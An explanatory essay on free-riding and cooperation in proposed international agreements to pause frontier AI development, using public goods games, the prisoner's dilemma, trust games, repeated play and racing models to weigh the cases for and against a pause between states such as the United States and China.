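# Free-riding and cooperation in international agreements to pause frontier AI development

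## The free-rider problem in a pause agreement

In a pause agreement, states agree to temporarily stop developing AI systems above a stated capability. Those who propose one worry mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that would outdo humans at essentially every cognitive task, and about the frontier systems (the most capable of the day) that lead up to it. If such a system escaped human control, the harm would spread beyond the country that built it. Restraint therefore protects every country, including those that show none. A government may reason that it can let the others pause, share in the safety and use the time to get ahead, but if every government reasons this way, none will pause.

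Economists say a party is free-riding when it enjoys the safety that others' restraint provides without restraining itself. They have a few related models for working out how strong the temptation to free-ride must be before an agreement fails, and which changes in the players' situation would remove that temptation.

### What states would have to do

The fullest draft agreement comes from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely.

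MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft describes extensive duties for member states. A member state would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, or individual arithmetic steps). It would report runs above 10²² FLOP to a joint technical body, which could monitor and halt them. It would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, roughly $500,000 of hardware in 2025, into facilities under that body's supervision. It would also let the body track the manufacture and sale of AI chips, restrict research into more efficient training methods, and admit inspectors at short notice. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit, so a developer could not lawfully repeat that run, though people could keep using existing models.

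Three other proposals recur in the debate, and they ask for rather different things:

- The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025, is a short petition. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in".
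- "Plan A" is the recommendation in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that this nonprofit research group released in July 2026. In it the American and Chinese governments regulate frontier AI jointly, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 when it would otherwise have come in 2030.
- Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants companies to slow down without stopping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lays out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that proves possible.

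Amodei rejects a pause and proposes pacing, meaning that capability advances no faster than safety work allows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The third step of his plan still faces the same problem as MIRI's treaty, since a country that slows down can lose ground to one that does not. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* highlighted his condition that no slowdown may let China overtake the United States and its allies.

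According to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that a real pause would require several major companies in several countries to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. The company also said the temptation to keep going quietly would be enormous.

### AI safety as a global public good

A public good is something whose benefits nobody can keep from others, and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. A lighthouse is the usual example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as international examples. It contrasts these with ocean fish stocks, which are open to all but shrink as people use them, and with satellite networks, which many can use at once but whose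 owners can exclude outsiders.

Protection against an AI catastrophe fits the definition well. If a pause lowers the chance that some system slips out of control, it does so for members and non-members alike, and the members cannot withhold the benefit from a country that stayed out. Blomquist and colleagues expect the usual result, that companies and governments put too little into safety because each pays the whole cost of its own effort and receives only part of the benefit.

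A racing state hopes to gain a private good, since the country that owns a more capable system can keep the resulting military or commercial lead for itself. Under a pause, each state therefore gives up a private good, which may be large, in return for a public one. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, giving up the American technological lead, putting sensitive information at risk through inspections, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets.

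Some public goods are provided despite free-riding because one actor gains enough from them to pay for them alone. The economist Mancur Olson called groups with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power might play this part in AI safety, for instance by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests. That seems plausible for safety research or technical standards, but much less plausible for a pause, because one state can't abstain on behalf of the others. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

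### The linear public goods game

The standard model of free-riding strips the problem down to a few numbers. There are N players, and each begins with an endowment e. Each player i puts some amount gᵢ, between 0 and e, into a common pot and keeps the rest. An organiser multiplies the pot by a factor r and divides the result equally among all N players, whatever each of them put in. Player i ends up with

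payoff of i = e − gᵢ + (r/N) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

A player who puts one unit in the pot gets back r/N, and the group as a whole gets r. The game is a dilemma when r lies between 1 and N, because each contribution then benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off. If r were below 1, the group would lose from each contribution, and if r were above N, each player would contribute out of self-interest.

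Take four players with 20 units each and a multiplier of 1.6. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80, grows to 128 and pays each player 32. Now let one of them keep its 20. The pot holds 60 and grows to 96, so each player draws 24 from it, and the free-rider has 24 + 20 = 44. If nobody contributes, each simply keeps 20. The full set of cases for one player, with every player contributing all or nothing, looks like this:

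| How many of the other three contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

The payoff for contributing nothing, in the right-hand column, is always 12 higher. A player therefore does best by contributing nothing, whatever it believes about the others and whatever they have promised. The only equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone) is for everyone to contribute nothing, which is the worst outcome for the group. Each player then gets 20, when each could have had 32.

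In a pause agreement, the endowment corresponds to a state's capacity to advance AI, and the contribution corresponds to the part of that capacity the state leaves unused. The multiplier, r, is the value to all states together of the safety from one state's restraint, divided by the value of what that state gives up. The figures above are illustrative. Nobody has measured r for a pause, and people who disagree about AI risk are in effect disagreeing about its value.

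### Two states and four payoffs

Much of the argument about a pause concerns two countries, the United States and China, and with two players the choice comes down to four payoffs. Each state either pauses or races, where racing means developing AI capability as fast as possible. Write

- T for what a state gets by racing while the other pauses,
- C for what each gets if both pause,
- R for what each gets if both race,
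- S for what a state gets by pausing while the other races.

With two players, 20 units each and the same multiplier of 1.6, the public goods game gives T = 36, C = 32, R = 20 and S = 16.

A state deciding what to do has two comparisons to make. If it expects the rival to pause, it compares T with C. If it expects the rival to race, it compares R with S. Each comparison can go either way, so there are four possible games (ties aside):

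| | Against a racing rival, racing pays more (R > S) | Against a racing rival, pausing pays more (S > R) |
|---|---|---|
| **Against a pausing rival, racing pays more (T > C)** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **Against a pausing rival, pausing pays more (C > T)** | Trust game | Pausing is always best |

In the prisoner's dilemma the order is T > C > R > S. Each state does better by racing whether the other pauses or races, so both race, even though both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race (C > R). If a state instead prefers a joint race, there is no dilemma, and it would not want to sign a pause agreement.

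The trust game, which game theorists also call the stag hunt or the assurance game, has two equilibria. A joint pause holds, since neither side wants to leave it, and a joint race holds too, since neither side wants to be the only one to stop. What each state does depends on how likely it thinks the other is to pause. Call that probability p. Pausing brings pC + (1 − p)S on average and racing brings pT + (1 − p)R, so pausing is the better bet when

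p > (R − S) / [(C − T) + (R − S)]

A state will pause only if it is confident enough that others will too, and it needs more confidence the worse it would be to pause alone. Two governments that both want a pause can still end up racing because neither is sure enough that the other will pause.

Chicken has the order T > C > S > R. A joint race is now the worst outcome for both states, so a state that is certain its rival will race prefers to pause. In the stable outcomes, one state races and the other pauses, so each has a reason to convince the other that it will never yield. In the remaining game, where C > T and S > R, a state pauses whatever its rival does. It needs no treaty to do so, though it may need to be persuaded that these are its payoffs.

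People who argue about a pause often have different games in mind without saying so. MIRI calls the race a "coordination problem", arguing that it is in nobody's interest to build machines that then go rogue. Taken literally, this means that C exceeds T, which puts the two powers in the trust game. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* uses the same idea in its account of Plan A, where an arms control deal is meant to let both countries take their time without fearing that the other will cut corners and race ahead. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", cited by Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*, fits a high T and a low S. If he is right, reassurance alone will not be enough, because even a state that fully trusts its rival to pause would still race.

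### When the game repeats

The analysis so far assumes that each state chooses once. A real pause would run for years, and a state considering a breach, meaning a secret or open return to development, would have to think about what the others would do afterwards. This repetition can sustain a joint pause even in the prisoner's dilemma.

The simplest strategy that does this is the grim trigger: pause until the first breach by anyone, then race for ever. Suppose that the players follow it, and let δ be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. A state that keeps to the pause receives C in every period, which is worth

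C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

A state that breaches receives T once, while the others are still pausing, and R in every period after that:

T + δR + δ²R + … = T + δR / (1 − δ)

Keeping the pause is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

The numerator is what a state gains in the period when it breaches the pause. The denominator is how much its payoff falls from that period to the joint race that follows. A pause is easier to sustain when a breach gains a state little and the race afterwards is bad for it.

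In the four-player example, T = 44, C = 32 and R = 20, so the condition is δ ≥ 12/24 = 0.5. At δ = 0.5, keeping to the pause and breaching it are each worth 64. A more patient state, with δ = 0.8, values the pause at 160 and the breach at 124, so it stays in the agreement. A state with δ = 0.3 values them at about 46 and 53, so it leaves.

The same condition has a general form for the linear public goods game. A lone free-rider gets T = e + (N − 1)re/N, full contribution gives C = re, and no contribution gives R = e. Substituting these, the endowment cancels and

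δ ≥ (N − r) / [r(N − 1)]

With N = 4 and r = 1.6, this is 2.4/4.8, or 0.5 again. With two players and the same r, the requirement is 0.25, and it rises towards 1/r as the group grows.

The result shows that patient states can sustain a pause, but they may not, because racing in every period is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whatever the discount factor. The threat to punish defection by racing must also be credible. It is credible in the prisoner's dilemma, where a state's best response to a rival that races is to race too. In Chicken, a joint race is the worst outcome for everyone, so a rival may well doubt that a state would choose it as a punishment.

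The discount factor reflects both a state's patience and the chance that the game continues. If the game might end after each period, a state should multiply its ordinary discount factor by the chance that play goes on. A government that weights next year at 0.9 but sees only an even chance that next year's choice will still matter has an effective δ of 0.45, just short of what cooperation requires in the four-player example. Critics of a pause focus on this chance, arguing that the first decisive AI system would end the game before anyone could retaliate.

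### Where a pause departs from the textbook game

In the textbook game, players contribute by paying into a pot, and anyone can count the payments. A state contributes to a pause by abstaining, so the other members must verify that no frontier development is happening anywhere on its territory. In a statement carried by Channels TV, Anthropic judged this harder than nuclear arms control, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. MIRI's draft therefore deals much more with chips, which are physical objects made in a handful of factories, than with software.

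Abstention, unlike payment, is available mainly to countries with frontier developers, so a few states bear the burden of a pause that benefits every state. The findings from safety research also remain after a state stops funding it, whereas a state that pauses for three years and then resumes leaves behind only the delay, which is worth something if people have used the time. Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes that even one or two extra years, if spent on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend), could greatly reduce the risk. In the model, the multiplier r therefore depends on what people do during the pause as well as on how many states join it.

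Contributions also add up differently in a pause. In the linear game each one counts separately, so when one player in four free-rides, the other three still draw 24 each from the pot, more than the 20 they would have had with no contributions. A pause offers no such partial benefit if one racing state is enough to bring about the catastrophe. For this reason, Scher and colleagues insist that a halt must cover all countries. They estimate that even if the United States and China paused together, the next closest developer would overtake them, probably within a couple of years, if nobody enforced the pause on the rest of the world.

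A threshold game represents this problem better than a linear one. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) used such a game to study whether AI researchers would follow voluntary ethics guidelines. Each player can cooperate by giving up a share k of its endowment. If too few players in the group cooperate, there is a probability q that everyone in the group, including those who cooperated, loses a share m of their original endowment. If enough cooperate, the group avoids this loss.

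Their formula can be applied to a pause by setting the threshold at full participation. Suppose, again for illustration, that a state gives up a tenth of its endowment by pausing (k = 0.1) and that failure brings an even chance of losing 40 per cent of it (q = 0.5, m = 0.4). If everyone else pauses, a state keeps 0.9 of its endowment by pausing and can expect 0.8 if it breaches, so it pauses. If anyone else has already breached, it can expect 0.7 from pausing and 0.8 from racing, so it races. The free-rider problem has become a trust game, in which universal pausing is an equilibrium if q × m exceeds k. If the threshold is lowered to three players out of four, the incentive to free-ride returns, because a state that expects the other three to pause can breach and keep its whole endowment.

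The fragility of a pause therefore has an unexpected benefit. When one breach ruins the whole arrangement, no state can breach it and still count on the others' restraint for safety. In simulations by LaCroix and Mohseni, universal defection is the only stable state for some parameter values, while for others there is a second stable state in which cooperators and defectors coexist. A defector in their game saves only the cost of cooperating, whereas a state that breaches a pause may also hope for a decisive lead, which matters a great deal between rival powers.

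That lead can be put back in, along with the fact that the free-rider in a pause bears the danger it creates. A factory that pollutes a river may stand upstream of the damage. A state that builds an uncontrollable system is among its victims. Start from the two-player payoffs above (T = 36, C = 32, R = 20, S = 16) and subtract from both states an expected loss whenever anyone races:

| Loss to each state if one races | Loss to each state if both race | T | C | R | S | Resulting game |
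|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 34 | 32 | 18 | 14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 32 | 12 | 8 | Trust game |
| 3 | 9 | 33 | 32 | 11 | 13 | Chicken |
| 8 | 14 | 28 | 32 | 6 | 8 | Pausing is always best |

In the top two rows, a single racer brings the full danger. A state gains no safety by pausing alone, so R stays above S. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause too only if the loss exceeds the 4 units it would gain by racing. When it does, the confidence each side needs that the other will pause is 4 divided by the loss. That is 80 per cent for a loss of 5 and 50 per cent for a loss of 8, so a greater danger makes a pause possible with less trust. In the bottom two rows, a second racer adds to the danger, perhaps because competition leads both to skimp on safety. A state then has some reason to pause even if its rival races.

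All of this depends on what governments believe. LaCroix and Mohseni call q and m *perceived* risk and *perceived* magnitude, and two governments can perceive different games when they look at the same technology. Suppose one government puts the loss at 2 and the other puts it at 8, whoever races. The first faces a prisoner's dilemma and races. The second would have paused with a partner, but it can see that the first won't pause, so it races too. If they meet only once, the less worried government decides the outcome for both. If they meet repeatedly, the grim-trigger condition for the less worried government is (34 − 32)/(34 − 18), or 0.125, half of what it would be if racing carried no danger.

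## The case that racing wins and a pause unravels

Pessimists about a pause think that even a government that takes the dangers of AI seriously should race, because the first state to build a decisive system would win for good and no one could punish it afterwards. By a decisive system they usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the economic and military work that now takes human thought, or the superintelligence that might soon follow it.

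### The dominance argument

If its rival pauses, a state that keeps racing gets the decisive system first. If the rival races, a state that pauses lets the rival get it first. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy, and no assurance about the rival's intentions would change the state's decision.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in 2024, and the commentator Hunter Ash made another in 2026. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post that disputes both, quotes Ash: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Ash thinks nothing like nuclear deterrence would work here, because a state that had already lost could not retaliate by starting to build its own system.

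According to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September 2026 that rushed regulation would make the United States "lose the race to China", and Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Cruz's remark covers only half of the argument for racing, because it ranks a joint race above pausing alone (R > S) but leaves open whether a joint pause would be better than either.

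Castro (2025), in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, makes the economic argument that nations that restrict inquiry fall behind. He prefers audits and incident monitoring for high-risk systems to a ban, and thinks calls for a ban rest on speculation. In the model's terms, he rates the loss from racing as low and the cost of pausing as high.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) sets the argument out as a ranking of outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Each cell gives the rank for player A, then for player B, then for humanity:

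| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 2 |
| **A races** | 4, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |

Overfishing and climate change start with the same ranking of outcomes, but the ranking changes over time. Nobody profits from an overfished sea, so the reward for cheating shrinks as the damage grows, and repeated dealings let the others punish a cheat. Eventually joint restraint becomes the best outcome for the players too, and the dilemma turns into a trust game. The post argues that AI has no such mechanism. Capability doesn't run out with use, the first to arrive may lock in its lead, and outsiders can't easily see how far ahead a rival is or how carelessly it works. The reward for racing alone therefore stays at 4. Governments will act on that reward as long as they believe in it, even if it isn't real.

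### Skimping on safety to finish first

The formal argument predates the current rivalry between the United States and China. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

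Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. The price is an extra risk of ε whenever it wins, which happens one time in n. In equilibrium the gain, εse/μ, equals the cost, ε/n, so

s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ is at least en

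Armstrong and colleagues also derive the chance of disaster when each team knows its own capability, and when each team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances for μ = 1.5, a value picked here for illustration:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
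| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Greater enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, knowing how far along each team is also raises the risk. A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know where anyone stands has less reason to do so.

There are exceptions. With low enmity, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, as the last two rows of the table show. When teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger if skill counts for much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then take risks and the winner of a large field is seldom weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the chance of disaster falls from about 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five.

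Teams in this model choose how carefully to build but cannot choose to pause, so the model explains why racers take risks that all of them would rather avoid, but it does not show that an agreement among them would fail. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects and making agreements that move teams away from the equilibrium. Anyone who expects a pause to unravel still has to explain why such agreements would break down.

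### When the game is about to end

One such explanation is that a pause would require four conditions, none of which holds: the game would have to continue indefinitely, states would have to be able to verify compliance, pausing would have to be rational for a state unsure of its rival, and uncertainty would have to favour caution.

The need for indefinite play comes from the grim trigger, which deters a breach only if the cheater expects to live with the consequences. Let q now stand for the chance that play ends in any given period because someone has built the decisive system. The effective discount factor is then δ(1 − q), and the four-player example in the previous section required at least 0.5. For a fairly patient state, with δ = 0.9, the condition is

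0.9 × (1 − q) ≥ 0.5, or q ≤ 0.44

Such a state would keep the pause if it saw a one-in-three chance each period that the game was about to end, but not if it saw an even chance. That leaves a good deal of room. A decisive prize takes most of it away, because it raises T, the payoff from racing while the others pause. With C = 32 and R = 20 as before:

| Payoff to the cheater (T) | Discount factor needed | Highest q at which the pause holds (δ = 0.9) |
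|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 56 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 140 | 0.90 | 0 |

With any prize above 140, this state would cheat even if it were sure that the game would go on for ever.

Cooperation can last even if the game is certain to end eventually, though some pessimists claim otherwise. If q stays at 0.1, the game will end sooner or later, yet the effective discount factor is 0.81, well above the 0.5 required in the first row. A foreseeable end does far more damage. If everyone knows that period 10 is the last, nobody can punish a breach in period 10, so everyone races then. In period 9 the players expect a race to follow whatever they do, so they lose nothing by racing immediately. The same reasoning carries back to period 1, and the pause unravels. It can also unravel without a fixed last period, if everyone knows that q will pass the limit by a certain date and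 stay above it.

In *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon of the policy institute RAND model this problem. In each period until AGI arrives, states choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. As states come to believe that AGI is near, less time remains to punish cheating, and verification loses its power to deter it. Sytsma and Moon think that only measures linking a state's position after AGI to its conduct beforehand might still deter cheating at that point.

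However, how near the end seems depends partly on the pause itself. If the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted worked as intended, its limits on training runs and on research into more efficient methods would keep q low for as long as states obeyed them. The end-of-game objection is therefore much stronger against a pause that begins when AGI looks months away than against one that begins early. Pessimists reply that chips and ideas would keep accumulating during the pause, making the last step easier and more tempting each year.

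A fixed q also hides the fact that a breach may itself end the game, in the cheater's favour. Take the four-player payoffs and δ = 0.9 again. Keeping the pause for ever is worth 32/(1 − 0.9) = 320. A cheater gets 44 at once. Suppose that it then wins outright with probability w, which is worth 1,000 from the next period on, and otherwise faces an endless race worth 200. The breach is worth

44 + 0.9 × [1,000w + 200(1 − w)]

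This exceeds 320 once w passes about 0.13, so a state that would never cheat for the immediate 44 might cheat for a one-in-seven chance of winning everything.

### Secrecy, regret and doubt about the rival

A country could cross the decisive threshold in AI without anyone else noticing, whereas a nuclear weapon wins its owner nothing until it is used, which everyone would know about within minutes. Pessimists add that a covert AI programme may look exactly like safety research, or like work on harmless specialised systems, until it succeeds. How soon inspectors could find one depends in practice on the chips, electricity and people it needs. But deterrence requires only a good enough chance of discovery, even if inspectors could never be certain.

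The claim that pausing is irrational rests on the minimax regret rule, which is a way to choose when the odds are unknown. For each option, a player works out how much worse it would do in each possible situation than if it had made the best choice for that situation. This shortfall is its regret, and the player picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. On this account, a state should race, because it would risk losing only the modest benefits of a pause, while a state that paused as its rival secretly won would have an enormous regret.

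The conclusion depends on which situations the state considers. In this illustration, the top two rows assume that the winner can control what it builds, and the bottom two assume that any race ends in catastrophe:

| Situation | Payoff from pausing | Payoff from racing | Regret from pausing | Regret from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable AI, rival pauses | 32 | 100 | 68 | 0 |
| Controllable AI, rival races | −100 | 20 | 120 | 0 |
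| Uncontrollable AI, rival pauses | 32 | −1,000 | 0 | 1,032 |
| Uncontrollable AI, rival races | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the state considers only the top two rows, its largest regret is 120 from pausing and 0 from racing, so minimising its largest regret favours racing. If it also considers the bottom two, its largest regret from racing is 1,032, and the same rule favours pausing. The rule favours racing only if the state has ruled out causing the disaster itself, or considers that disaster a smaller loss than defeat.

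Pessimists also deny that uncertainty is a reason to pause. They argue that pausing is cautious only for a state that is nearly sure its rival is pausing too, and that each side's confidence in the other should fall over time as cheating becomes more tempting. They doubt that a delay would settle how dangerous AI is, since people could read the same evidence as a sign of safety or of danger. They also expect the most reckless states to be the ones that cheat, so a pause might give them the lead.

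This last worry seems the most serious of the three, because it holds even if most states are honest. The trust game gives a less one-sided answer on confidence. In the two-player example of the previous section, where a single racer brought the full danger, the required chance that the rival would pause was 4 divided by the expected loss, or only 10 per cent for a loss of 40. If pausing alone also means a strategic defeat that adds 36 to the loss, the required chance rises to 53 per cent. A state therefore has to weigh its doubts about the rival, which favour racing, against its doubts about the technology, which favour pausing.

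### Where two RAND models draw the line

In two other RAND models, the pessimists' conclusion holds under some assumptions but not others. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries, exactly one of which will build AGI. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to managing risks. The country that builds AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls below one half, to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

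A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected advantage and pays c. Abraham and colleagues find a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game, which is the trust game under another name, when c is the larger. Suppose, for illustration, that A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, so that accelerating alone gains 20:

| Payoff to a country | Danger costs 10 | Danger costs 30 |
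|---|---|---|
| It alone accelerates (T) | 70 | 50 |
| Both keep the baseline pace (C) | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate (R) | 50 | 30 |
| The other alone accelerates (S) | 30 | 10 |
| Resulting game | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game |

In the right-hand column, a country keeps to the baseline pace if it thinks the other is more than 67 per cent likely to do the same. That figure is the gain from accelerating divided by the loss from the danger (20/30).

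Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again each period until AGI arrives. Write q for the chance that it arrives in a given period. Whenever it doesn't, each country collects an interim return from ordinary progress: C′ if both keep the baseline pace, R′ if both accelerate, and T′ for a country that accelerates alone. With the grim trigger as the punishment, their condition for cooperation becomes

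c + [(1 − q)/q] × (C′ − R′) > q(0.5 − x)(A − B) + (1 − q)(T′ − R′)

The left side contains the danger avoided and the interim returns that a breach would forfeit, and the right side contains the cheater's immediate gains. In the prisoner's dilemma from the table, with c = 10, C′ = 3, R′ = 1 and T′ = 5, cooperation holds as long as q is below 0.5. If A rises from 100 to 180, q must be below about 0.30. Steady returns can outweigh the prize only if AGI is distant and not too valuable.

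The model fits pacing better than a pause, since even its cautious option leads to AGI. The chance that AGI arrives also stays the same whatever the two countries do, so acceleration affects who wins but not when. The model therefore leaves out the main benefit a pause is meant to bring, which is more time for safety research. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries view the risks and rewards the same way, and that one accelerating country is no less dangerous than two. They list both assumptions among those that future work might relax.

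*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a game where mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but sabotage is each side's dominant strategy. If they play only once, the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

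The result for repeated play contradicts the textbook expectation that repetition helps cooperation. But it fits the end-of-game problem, because the prospect of further rounds does little to reassure a country that fears one of them will produce a decisive weapon. Root finds conditions that could support cooperation only after adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems to others. In both models, then, rivals escape the dilemma when the shared danger is large enough relative to the prize.

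### Whether the prize is worth winning

The dominance argument requires T to be greater than C, meaning that winning an unsafe race must be worth more than a joint pause. Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute this assumption in *The Manhattan Trap*. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, since it raises the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the system and undermining liberal democracy. They conclude that the powers face a trust dilemma, or trust game, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

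*Why AGI is not like climate change*, though pessimistic, says the strongest objection to its own ranking is that racing alone earns a 4 only if the racer can control what it builds, and hurrying makes that less likely. In the example of the cheater who might win everything, if the winner controls its system only half the time and a disaster is valued at zero, the chance of winning needed to make cheating worthwhile rises from 13 to 36 per cent. If the winner's chance of keeping control falls below about 31 per cent, cheating isn't worthwhile even for a state that is certain to win.

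The prize may also be smaller than racers think. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, which might sometimes be unworkable. And if the loser's nuclear weapons still deterred the winner, the rivalry would continue after the race was won. But this argument is awkward for supporters of a pause, since a system too weak to bring dominance may also be too weak to cause the catastrophe they fear.

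A state could also prepare for AGI without trying to win the race or slow it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends this for the United States. The strategy focuses on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, partly by making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

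Even if Katzke and Futerman are right, a state that expects its rival to race will still race. A government that does not believe in the danger will also reject their argument and put T above C, however large the danger really is. In September 2026, President Trump called warnings of an AI threat a "sick conspiracy", according to CBS News.

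## The case that pausing can serve each state's own interest

A state that cares only about its own survival and power may still do best to pause if it expects its rival to pause too. People who hold this view think governments have mistaken a trust game for a prisoner's dilemma, because racing while the other side pauses (T) is worse for a state than a joint pause (C). In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) makes the weaker claim that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". If she is right, nobody has yet shown that racing is a dominant strategy.

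### Why a decisive weapon would endanger its builder

Katzke and Futerman begin with what advocates of racing already believe. For superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage, it would have to improve too quickly for rivals to keep pace and defeat their nuclear deterrents. The dangers Katzke and Futerman describe follow from these two requirements.

A nuclear-armed rival that saw such a system nearing completion would have a strong reason to stop it, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. It might also try to steal the system. The racing state would find it hard to escape both dangers, because protecting its work from spies, which it must do to keep its lead, makes an attack more attractive. Katzke and Futerman see three possible ways out. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no need to race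 it. The project might stay secret, but this is unlikely given the electricity and chips it would use. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, but the race would then be too close to leave any margin for safety.

A state that avoided war would still have to control a system whose abilities had grown faster than anyone could develop ways to control it. If the state succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have as great an advantage over their own government as over foreign ones.

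War is the least certain of these dangers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also lists it among the main risks of racing, but gives reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither the United States nor China would readily go to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looked harmless. Rendall and his co-authors think an attack would be more likely if one side's systems were visibly improving at an explosive rate. A government that dismisses superintelligence therefore has less reason to attack a rival's project, but also less reason to pause its own.

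The argument also has a gap. The race is a trust game only if each state prefers a joint pause to racing alone, and a state racing alone has less to fear from haste because no rival is close behind. It could spend years on safety and still finish first. But much of the danger returns if it has to race in secret, because it must finish before anyone finds out.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust game with a table of payoffs. If the mixed cells are read in the order their definition requires, each state gets 10 from a joint pause and 1 from a joint race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should pause if it thinks the other is more than one-ninth (about 11 per cent) likely to pause. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

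They also give an example in which a selfish state would race despite the danger. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build its own if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Racing then carries the smaller risk, so it races. It would hold back if an agreement lowered its estimate for China to below 10 per cent, so in this example its choice depends on verification.

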